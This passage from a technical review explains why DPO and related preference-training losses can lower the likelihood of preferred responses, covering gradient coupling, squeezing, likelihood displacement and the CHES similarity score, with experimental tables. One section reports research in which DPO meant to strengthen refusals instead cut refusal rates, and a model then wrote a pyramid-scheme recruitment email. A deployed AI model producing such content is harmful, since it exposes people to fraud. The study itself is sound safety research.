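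SimPO's ratio can help or hurt, depending on what determines the gradient norms. When the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the ratio is 0.5, so the preferred response gets less weight per unit of log-probability. But if gradient norms grow in proportion to length, ‖b‖/‖a‖ is also 0.5, and SimPO's ratio is at the centre of the good range. Yuan and colleagues argue on similar grounds that SimPO should do better than DPO when the lengths differ greatly. The advantage disappears if something other than length, such as a few very unlikely tokens, causes the difference in norms.

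CPO's ratio is always above 1 and grows during training, because the push against the rejected response weakens as the gap widens while the likelihood term stays constant. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the ratio is 2 when the two responses are equally likely and 5.2 at a gap of 20. If the gradients kept the values in the example, CPO would leave the good range at a gap of about 7, and after that both responses would become more likely.

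Chen, Wu and colleagues tracked the ratio and the range during training on models from Pythia 410M to Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The cosine between the two gradients was typically positive. On the Pythia models, DPO and IPO repeatedly fell below the range, and both log-probabilities declined. CPO often reached or passed the upper edge, and both log-probabilities rose. The effect was milder on Qwen2.5 7B, where DPO fluctuated around the range and the preferred response's log-probability slowly declined. DPO's ratio is fixed at 1, so it can leave the range only when changes in the gradients move the range.

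### Why shared wording couples the gradients

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. This makes a·b the sum of the inner products between each token's gradient in one response and each token's gradient in the other. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that differ in one word in the middle, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative".

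Both responses have the same tokens in the same context until the word where they differ. The gradients for these shared tokens are identical and cancel in a − b, so the tokens contribute nothing to the step under DPO. Their probabilities also stay the same in the simplified model that Yuan and colleagues use, where the logits at each position can move independently. In a real network they can still shift, because the step changes parameters they depend on. A loss with a weight ratio of 2 doesn't cancel these gradients, so it pushes the probability of the shared opening up.

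At the differing word, two tokens compete in the same context. Raising "positive" and lowering "negative" have opposite effects on all the other tokens in the vocabulary, and these effects cancel. What remains is a push of +1 on the logit of "positive" and −1 on the logit of "negative". If the current probabilities of the two words are p_w and p_l, their log-probabilities change in proportion to

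1 − p_w + p_l for the preferred word

−(1 + p_w − p_l) for the rejected word

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the changes are +0.7 and −1.3. (The formula for the preferred word has two signs the wrong way round in the main text of the paper, but is correct in its appendix.)

Yuan and colleagues prove a theorem for responses of a single token, with only the network's last layer in training. They assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens, including the two in the pair. If h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer receives, then

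a·b = −‖h‖²/M and ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² = ‖h‖² · (M − 1)/M

The inner product is negative, so the preferred token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls. The even spread is needed for the negative inner product but not for the direction of these changes, because 1 − p_w + p_l cannot be negative. The restriction to the last layer matters more, because when earlier layers also train, the hidden state moves in a direction that depends on the tokens' embeddings, and even a single preferred token can lose probability.

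A corollary covers longer responses that differ only in their last token. It guarantees that the preferred response's last token becomes more likely, but the whole response may not, because the training step can still lower the probabilities of the earlier tokens.

After the differing word, both responses have the same tokens but in different contexts. DPO pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "positive" and down after "negative". *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) points out that these opposing signals on a shared token may cancel and slow learning. They cancel completely only if the model makes the same predictions in both contexts. Suppose the model gives a shared token a probability of 0.8 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the rejected one, with two other tokens splitting the remainder equally. The upward push on the shared token's logit is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the downward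 push is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both pushes act on the same logits, the net effect is −0.2 on the shared token and +0.1 on each of the others. The shared token's log-probability then falls by 0.06 in the preferred response and by 0.12 in the rejected one.

A loss of 0.06 is small compared with the gain of 0.7 at the differing word, but it recurs at every shared token that follows. At these values, 12 such tokens cancel the gain, and any more make the preferred response as a whole less likely.

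This result depends on Yuan and colleagues' assumption, taken from earlier work, that the shared tokens are more likely after the preferred word than after the rejected one. That is plausible when the rejected word is a mistake that makes the rest of the text fit badly, such as a wrong number in a calculation. It is less obvious for "positive" and "negative", which lead into "sentiment" equally well. If the shared tokens are more likely after the rejected word, the net push changes sign and their probabilities rise in both responses.

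Some tasks produce nearly identical pairs. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract structured records from text. The correct and incorrect records share field names, brackets and most values, and may differ in only one label. They argue that DPO can widen the margin on such pairs while lowering the probability of correct labels the model is unsure about.

If shared content is the cause, penalising the shared parts of rejected responses less should help. Dutulescu and colleagues measured the inner product between each rejected token's gradient and the gradients of preferred responses, and reduced the penalty on tokens where it was high. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this raised the average score across 11 benchmarks by 0.97 points over standard DPO. The gain is modest, and benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about the probabilities, but the method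 is based on the inner product, which is the source of the coupling according to the theory.

### Experiments on summaries and sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a data set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They tried ten losses and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries in held-out pairs. Under every loss, the two log-probabilities tended to rise and fall together from one measurement to the next. This is direct evidence of coupling, because a loss that depends only on the margin would not by itself make them move together.

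The overall trends differed between losses. Under DPO and R-DPO, both log-probabilities fell, the rejected one by more. Under SimPO and the length-averaged version of IPO, both per-token averages fell. The preferred response became more likely under CPO and three other losses that directly reward its likelihood. It also became more likely under SPPO, which gives each response its own target and has a weight ratio above 1, while the rejected response became less likely.

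The results for DPO and SimPO are a weak test of the theory, which allows the probabilities to rise or fall under either loss, depending on the gradients. The other losses are a stronger test, and the preferred response's probability rose wherever the design keeps the weight ratio above 1. Smaller models behave similarly under DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia 410M, trained on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, both log-probabilities can fall after the switch from SFT to DPO even as the gap between them widens.

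To test the token-level account, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with DPO on short statements such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The preferred response gave the correct sentiment and the rejected response the opposite one. They varied only the amount of identical text after the differing word:

| Preferred response | Its log-probability | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive." | rose | soon negative |
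| "Positive sentiment." | fell | positive |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | fell further | positive and higher |

The order is as predicted. In a further set of responses with shared text on both sides, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine similarity, while those of identical tokens had much higher similarities, some close to 1. Because the responses differed almost only in the length of the shared ending, this is the clearest evidence that shared text after the difference lowers the likelihood of the preferred response.

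### Where the first-order analysis falls short

The same experiment contradicts the formula for a single step. Yuan and colleagues compared the measured cosines with the ratio of the gradient norms and found that their condition for the preferred response's probability to rise was met for both the short and the long ending, yet the probability fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation, which assumes each log-probability changes linearly during a step, may be too loose.

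The softmax makes this plausible because a log-probability is a concave function of the logits. As the logits move further in one direction, the log-probability rises more slowly or falls faster. If only the last layer is trained, the terms that the approximation omits can therefore only lower the two log-probabilities, and a large enough step can turn a small predicted rise into a fall. If all layers are trained, the omitted terms can have either sign.

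The derivation also covers only a single pair and plain gradient descent, and practical training uses neither. Each step combines many pairs (32 in the runs of Chen, Wu and colleagues), so its effect on a response's log-probability depends on the gradients of every other response in the batch. In the sentiment data, all the pairs have the same ending, and many pairs push on the same few words in each step. The usual optimisers, such as AdamW, also rescale each parameter's update separately, so the step no longer points along d_w · a − d_l · b, and a cosine computed from the raw gradients can give the wrong sign.

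Even when the signs are right, they are right only at the moment the gradients are measured. Chen, Wu and colleagues present the good range as a local condition, not a forecast of a whole run. They trained Mistral 7B using CPO with reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients to hold the ratio near the centre of the range. The ratio stayed largely within the range, but both log-probabilities still fell together for short stretches.

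The formulas also describe only the two responses in the pair. When both become less likely, the probability they lose must go to other responses, and neither a nor b determines which ones.

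## Where the lost probability goes

When the preferred response becomes less likely, the harm depends on which other responses become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over training. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

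The log-probability of the preferred response can fall in the same way whether the lost probability goes to a better response or a worse one. In the earlier example with three responses, B loses probability at the exact optimum because C is better and gains. This is benign, but B's curve would be identical if the worse response A had gained instead. The harm also depends on the task. Only a few responses to a maths problem are correct, so Razin and colleagues regard almost any displacement there as catastrophic, and they count earlier reports of DPO lowering maths and reasoning scores as instances of it. A request for a recipe has many good answers, so losing one may do no harm.

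### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced the lost probability by analysing a single position where training pushes one token, y, down. The step is the reverse of an SFT step. It lowers the logit of y in proportion to 1 − p_y and raises the logit of every other token j in proportion to p_j, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

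Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and a step of one unit pushes down the last one. The logits change by +0.80, +0.15, +0.04 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are about 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. Only the first token becomes more likely. It gains 0.090, although the last token had only 0.010 to lose. Most of the gain comes from the two middle tokens, which training did not target. They lose probability because their logits rise by much less than the first token's.

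Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a softmax on top of a linear layer, they prove that the pushed token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The fate of the rest depends on the distribution. For a small step, the softmax derivative gives a simple rule: a token i other than the pushed one gains only if

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_y

The sum of squares is large when one token dominates. In the example it is 0.66, so the threshold is 0.65 and only the first token exceeds it. A smaller p_y raises the threshold further. The results are very different when training pushes down a likely token or when the distribution is flat:

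| Probabilities before | Token pushed down | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01 | last | 0.890, 0.087, 0.021, 0.002 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01 | first | 0.743, 0.198, 0.047, 0.011 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | last | 0.297, 0.297, 0.297, 0.109 |

Language models usually concentrate their next-token probability on a few tokens, as in the first two rows. The first row resembles training on off-policy data, in which other models or people wrote the responses and the rejected ones contain tokens that the model gives a low probability. On-policy responses come from the model itself, so more of their tokens are likely, as in the second row. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is one reason on-policy DPO tends to work better. *Gradient-Gated DPO* calls the especially severe suppression of regions that already had a low probability "valley collapse". Several later losses weaken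 the push on rejected responses in these regions.

The calculation also applies outside DPO. Reinforcement learning pushes down responses that score badly through the same softmax. The squeeze is milder because the responses are on-policy, but a sampled response can still contain a few unlikely tokens.

### The effect in trained models

To look for squeezing, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They took 5,000 training pairs each from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and from UltraFeedback, a collection of model responses rated by GPT-4. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the labelled pair and many other texts, including paraphrases by ChatGPT, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and the preferred response with its words shuffled.

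During SFT on the preferred responses, those responses became steadily more likely. Similar texts became slightly more likely at first and less likely later, while shuffled words became less likely from the start. During DPO after SFT, every kind of text measured became less likely. The preferred response declined more slowly than its paraphrases, and the rejected response declined faster than its paraphrases, so DPO raised the preferred response and lowered the rejected one only relative to similar texts.

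The probability of the model's most likely tokens rose at the same time. At each position in a preferred response, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the preceding text and recorded the log-probability of its most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90.

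This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It is weaker evidence about what the model would write, because the recorded tokens don't form a text, since each one follows the wording of the preferred response rather than the token recorded before it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrated predictions lead to repeated phrases, a well-known fault in generated text, and observed such repetition in their own models after DPO.

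The log-probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT on the preferred responses than after one or none. The theory predicts this, since longer SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked and the rejected response less likely, and squeezing is strongest when DPO pushes down an already unlikely response. The usual recipe of SFT followed by DPO can therefore make squeezing worse.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a related pattern in a toy model and in language models. The three properties are a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, a degradation into merely suppressing responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses absent from the training data. Dispersion and squeezing can occur together, because the most likely next token may well begin a response that nobody has labelled, and a loss that uses only the two labelled responses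 has no term that penalises that response.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If the damage comes from pushing down text that is already unlikely, making that text more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by running SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses, then running DPO as usual. Training on the rejected responses first is reasonable because many of them are decent answers too, and DPO pushes hard enough to lower their likelihood again. More likely tokens have smaller gradients, so the step against the rejected response also becomes smaller.

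They tested the idea on Qwen1.5 1.8B with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. ChatGPT and Claude 3 Haiku compared the new model's answers with those of a model that had gone through the standard recipe, on about 1,000 test prompts:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate over the standard recipe, ChatGPT judging | Win rate, Claude judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

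The new model was slightly worse than the standard one before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers, but better afterwards. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the other tracked texts fell more slowly than under the standard recipe. The sum for the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended well below the standard model's.

The new model was also trained on twice as many responses during SFT, so the comparison does not completely isolate squeezing. The extra training did not help by itself, though, because the model was not ahead before DPO. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only one small model and one data set. The two judges also disagreed about the size of the gain, and Claude's judgments showed almost none after two epochs.

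### Single-token pairs and the frozen hidden state

The squeezing calculation includes only the push on the rejected token. If the preferred token is an alternative at the same position, DPO also pushes that token up, and the effects on the other logits cancel, as they did for "positive" and "negative". Suppose that in the four-token example the second token is preferred and the last is rejected. After a step of one unit, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.33, 0.03 and 0.003. The preferred token's probability has more than doubled, and most of the increase came from the first token.

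Razin and colleagues prove that when each response is a single token and the hidden state h stays fixed, the preferred token never loses probability. Its log-probability changes at a rate that contains the factor 1 − p_w + p_l, which Yuan and colleagues also derived for the differing word. The hidden state is fixed in Yuan and colleagues' single-token theorem too, because only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when both tokens have the same context, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. In a long response, the contexts differ at every position after the two texts first diverge.

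To see what happens when the hidden state can move, as it does in a real network, Razin and colleagues used Persona, a data set of statements where the model answers in one word whether it would say something like that. They first ran one epoch of SFT and then 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of words:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
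|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

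When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the preferred response had its largest fall in probability, but the fall was harmless because nearly all the lost probability went to other tokens for the same answer, lower-case "yes" with or without a leading space. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning, as with "No" and "Never".

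The falls in the table are the largest between any two points in a run, so they can overstate the overall change. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was still among the three tokens that had gained the most probability after all 100 steps of DPO. Its probability had risen steeply and then partly fallen back. By the before-and-after definition, those runs did not end in displacement. The shift towards the opposite meaning could also be temporary. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front.

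The runs show that the preferred response can lose probability without several causes proposed in earlier work: long responses, many training pairs, limited model capacity and the SFT stage. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on one pair of single tokens, the preferred token's probability still fell far below its peak. It also fell without SFT and under IPO, though usually by less under IPO.

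### Moving away from "Never" can mean moving towards "Yes"

The last layer of a language model stores a list of weights for each token, which Razin and colleagues call the token's unembedding. The logit of token z is the inner product of its unembedding W_z with the hidden state. If training can change the hidden state, DPO moves it in the direction W_w − W_l, away from the rejected token's unembedding and towards the preferred one's. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

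W_z · (W_w − W_l)

A made-up case shows how the preferred token can lose. Let the hidden state be a single number, and let the unembeddings be +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", as if "Never" were a stronger "No". A fixed offset for each token sets the starting probabilities. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the hidden state moves by −1 − (−2) = +1:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
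|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| No (preferred) | −1 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

After the step, "No" is 122 times as likely as "Never", up from 45 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the hidden state has also moved towards "Yes", which gains all the probability that "No" and "Never" lose.

The example leaves out the last layer, which trains at the same time. Its update raises the logit of "No" and lowers that of "Never", each in proportion to ‖h‖², and this can outweigh the effect of the change in the hidden state. According to the theorem of Razin and colleagues, the preferred token's probability rises less or falls more when the inner product W_w · W_l is larger and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align more with W_w − W_l. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar unembeddings, which fits the results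 for "No" and "Never".

Measurements on the trained models agree with this account. The difference W_w − W_l has one part parallel to the preferred token's unembedding and one perpendicular to it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma 2B, their sizes were 0.16 and 3.14, so the hidden state moved in a direction almost perpendicular to the unembedding of "No". The perpendicular part was larger in all six settings, though for Llama 3 8B with "Sure" over "Yes" the two were nearly equal (0.67 and 0.71).

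Training on more pairs can add to the effect, even when the pairs don't contradict one another. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and "Yes" is preferred to "Maybe" on a second. If the two prompts have similar hidden states, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt whenever "Yes" is more likely than "Maybe" there.

The analysis simplifies real training in two ways. It treats each hidden state as a free parameter, but a network's hidden states depend on shared weights and cannot move independently. It also describes only the direction of change at one moment, which can reverse during a run, as it did in the OLMo runs, where the probability of "No" first rose and then collapsed.

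### A similarity score for preference pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues reduced the theory to a number that developers can compute for each pair before training. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, with "hidden embedding" as another name for the hidden state. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states at all positions in the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

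CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability. If H_w = (3, 0) and H_l = (4, 3), the score is 12 − 9 = 3. If H_l is (2, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 9 = −3.

The formula is a simplified form of the condition for gradient coupling, under which the likelihood of the preferred response falls when a·b exceeds ‖a‖². In the last layer, the gradient of a response is a sum over positions, and each term combines the hidden state with the model's prediction error at that position. The inner product of two gradients therefore contains the inner products of the hidden states, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the prediction errors. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and they set all of them to one, which reduces a·b − ‖a‖² to CHES. Computing CHES requires only a forward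 pass and no gradients, but because of the simplification, zero is not an exact boundary between a rising and a falling likelihood.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a data set by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs each: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of the model on each subset for one epoch of DPO, in three separate runs, and measured how the likelihood of the preferred responses in that subset changed. On UltraFeedback, the changes followed the predicted order across the subsets for every model they tested. Preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring subset and much less likely in the highest-scoring one. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

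Two simpler measures did not identify the response pairs that cause likelihood displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states. In subsets chosen by either measure, the preferred responses nearly always became more likely, and the few that became less likely did so only slightly.

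CHES also depends on response length. Hidden states of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. The rejected response was often the longer one in the highest-scoring pairs, while the preferred response was often longer in the lowest-scoring pairs. A longer response also tends to have a larger gradient, and this alone would make both probabilities fall when the rejected response is long. The experiment did not compare CHES with the difference in length, so some of CHES's success may come from length alone.

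The score also does not predict which responses will gain probability. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for the change in any response's log-probability, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they found no simple rule for their signs. They regard the question as open for responses of ordinary length. To test whether displacement does harm at that length, they used a task in which good responses are easy to tell from bad ones.

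### Training a model to refuse

The task was to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most of them, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers trained each model with DPO for one epoch on its own pairs from 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

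This training was meant only to increase refusals, but it reduced them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on the test prompts were similar. When asked for an email to persuade retired women to join a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two brief refusals in nearly the same words before DPO, but wrote the email afterwards.

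For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO then trains the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as it trained the smaller models to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of the preferred refusals fell, and probability shifted to compliant responses. Choosing the winner at random gave similar results, so how the reward model ranked the refusals was not the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs.

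Squeezing, at least in its original form, is an unlikely explanation here. On-policy data should weaken it, but the failure occurred even though the models had generated the responses themselves. Because they had, DPO was mostly lowering the probability of likely text, which spreads that probability across the alternatives. When the model already refuses most of the time, many of the alternatives to a refusal are harmful answers.

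Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first was to add an SFT term on the preferred response to the DPO loss, which directly rewards raising that response's likelihood. The second was to train on human-labelled pairs from SORRY-Bench, each with one refusal and one non-refusal, using responses written by a variety of models. The third was to keep only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores. The version of the score they used averages the hidden states instead of summing them, which reduces the effect of response length. Most pairs with two responses of the same type score high on this measure, so filtering removes many of them.

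| Training | Mean change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Mean change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO, filtered by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, although the preferred responses still became much less likely. The lost probability apparently went to other refusals, so the displacement was benign. The SFT term made the preferred responses more likely and stopped the models from becoming less safe. In this experiment, then, better behaviour did not require a higher likelihood for the preferred response.

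*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites this comparison to support its view that the trouble comes from noisy pairs, whose two responses the model barely distinguishes. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the filtered runs used only 5% of the training pairs, about 18, and so involved far less training than the run on all the pairs. Results were much the same when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. The human-labelled runs also used a lower learning rate than the others, so the size of their changes is hard to compare.

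The size of the original drop also depends on the training settings. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which the loss still went down, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times the rate in their other DPO experiments. A lower rate might have caused a smaller drop. They do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable and displacement may often be benign.

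## How the preference data shape the outcome

Whether a preferred response gains or loses probability under DPO depends partly on where it came from. If it resembles what the reference model already writes, some fall in its probability is a normal result of training. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a short argument for this.

### Why some fall is to be expected

Draw many responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios after training:

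Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

= −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log [π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the model changes. (The reference model comes first in this divergence, whereas it comes second in the RLHF objective.) In the earlier example with three responses, the log-ratios at the optimum for β = 0.5 are −2.61 for A, −0.61 for B and +1.39 for C. The reference model generates A half the time and C a fifth of the time, so the average is −1.21, even though the model has improved.

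The argument concerns all samples from the reference model. It extends to the preferred responses only if they are distributed like those samples. The usual recipe is meant to ensure this, because SFT on the preferred responses trains the reference model to write similar text. If SFT succeeded perfectly, any later change to the model would lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO runs on the Reddit summaries of TL;DR, using Pythia 2.8B. With SFT first, the log-ratios of both responses fell while the margin grew, whereas without SFT the log-ratio of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

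In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) doubt that the premise holds exactly in practice. A model fine-tuned on the preferred responses may not reproduce their distribution, and in many data sets both responses come from the reference model. They add that preferred responses often become less likely even in these cases, so other causes must contribute.

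The same algebra works for preferred responses from any source. If q is their distribution, their average log-ratio is

KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π_θ)

The average log-likelihood of the preferred responses therefore rises only if training brings the model closer to their source distribution q, and it can rise by at most the initial distance, KL(q ‖ π_ref). SFT on the preferred responses greatly reduces that distance before DPO begins. If a stronger model wrote the responses and the developer skips this SFT, the log-likelihood can rise much more.

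### Pairs sampled from the reference model

When both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference model, their average log-ratios add up to −2 · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), and they differ by the average margin. This determines both:

average log-ratio of y_w = (average margin)/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

average log-ratio of y_l = −(average margin)/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

For a small change to the model, the margin grows in proportion to the change and the divergence in proportion to its square. At first, then, the preferred responses rise by about as much as the rejected ones fall. As the model moves further, the divergence catches up and can pull the preferred responses below their starting point. The three-response example shows this at the exact optimum, with annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model:

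| β | Average margin | KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | Average log-ratio, preferred | Average log-ratio, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | +0.04 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.21 | −0.71 | −1.71 |

In the last two rows, the preferred responses lose probability under perfect training. The formulas apply to fresh samples, however, so a model trained on a small dataset can still memorise the preferred texts in it and make them more likely.

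### On-policy and off-policy pairs

On-policy responses are already typical of the model, so the likelihood of the preferred one has little room to rise. The likelihood of an off-policy preferred response can rise much more, but the rejected response may also cause stronger squeezing.

Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO can either lower or raise the likelihood of the preferred response. When they trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm prompts, with both responses sampled from the reference model, both responses became less likely. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and the greater contrast between the UltraFeedback responses. Another possible reason is that the UltraFeedback responses were initially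 further from the model's own. All three factors changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

*P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, is based on a stronger claim about off-policy data, that DPO cannot learn a preferred response the reference model would never produce. The paper's reasoning is that as the reference probability approaches zero, the log-ratio goes to infinity and the gradient vanishes. But every log-ratio starts at zero, however small the reference probability, so the pair begins with the same weight as any other.

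Even at the optimum, DPO shifts the log-probability gap between two responses by only Δr/β, where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With Δr = 3 and β = 0.1, the shift is 30. If a stronger model's answer has that reward lead but starts 80 below the usual answer of the model being trained, it ends up 50 below, and the trained model will almost never write it.

Tajwar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that on-policy sampling generally produces better models, especially when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. Later results are more mixed. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train several models on either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own, with the same judge model, PairRM, labelling both sets. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's,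 corrected here for length. The last column gives the share of direct comparisons in which PairRM preferred the starting model's responses to those in UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | Score before | After off-policy DPO | After on-policy DPO | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Zephyr 7B after off-policy DPO | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66% |
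| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |

(A table caption in the paper defines this share the other way round, but its decision rule and results fit only the definition given here.)

In these four cases, the better source was the one whose responses the judge preferred. But quality cannot be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. When training started from the SFT model, the Llama responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round of training on UltraFeedback, the Llama responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses first and good ones later. The evidence for this order comes from one model, and Zephyr's own responses gave the largest second-round gain, 12.5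 points.

### How good the responses need to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, examined the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already gone through SFT. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

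| Preferred response | Rejected response | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| best | worst | 36.5 |
| best | second best | 33.6 |
| second best | worst | 30.9 |
| middle | worst | 26.7 |
| second worst | worst | 25.8 |

Using the second-best response as the rejected one, instead of the worst, lowered performance by 2.9 points, while using a weaker preferred response lowered it by up to 10.7. Because a better preferred response also widens the quality gap, Pan and colleagues then varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant. Better preferred responses at a similar gap added 7 to 9 points, and a wider gap with identical preferred responses added about 1. On school maths problems, the choice of pairs made little difference.

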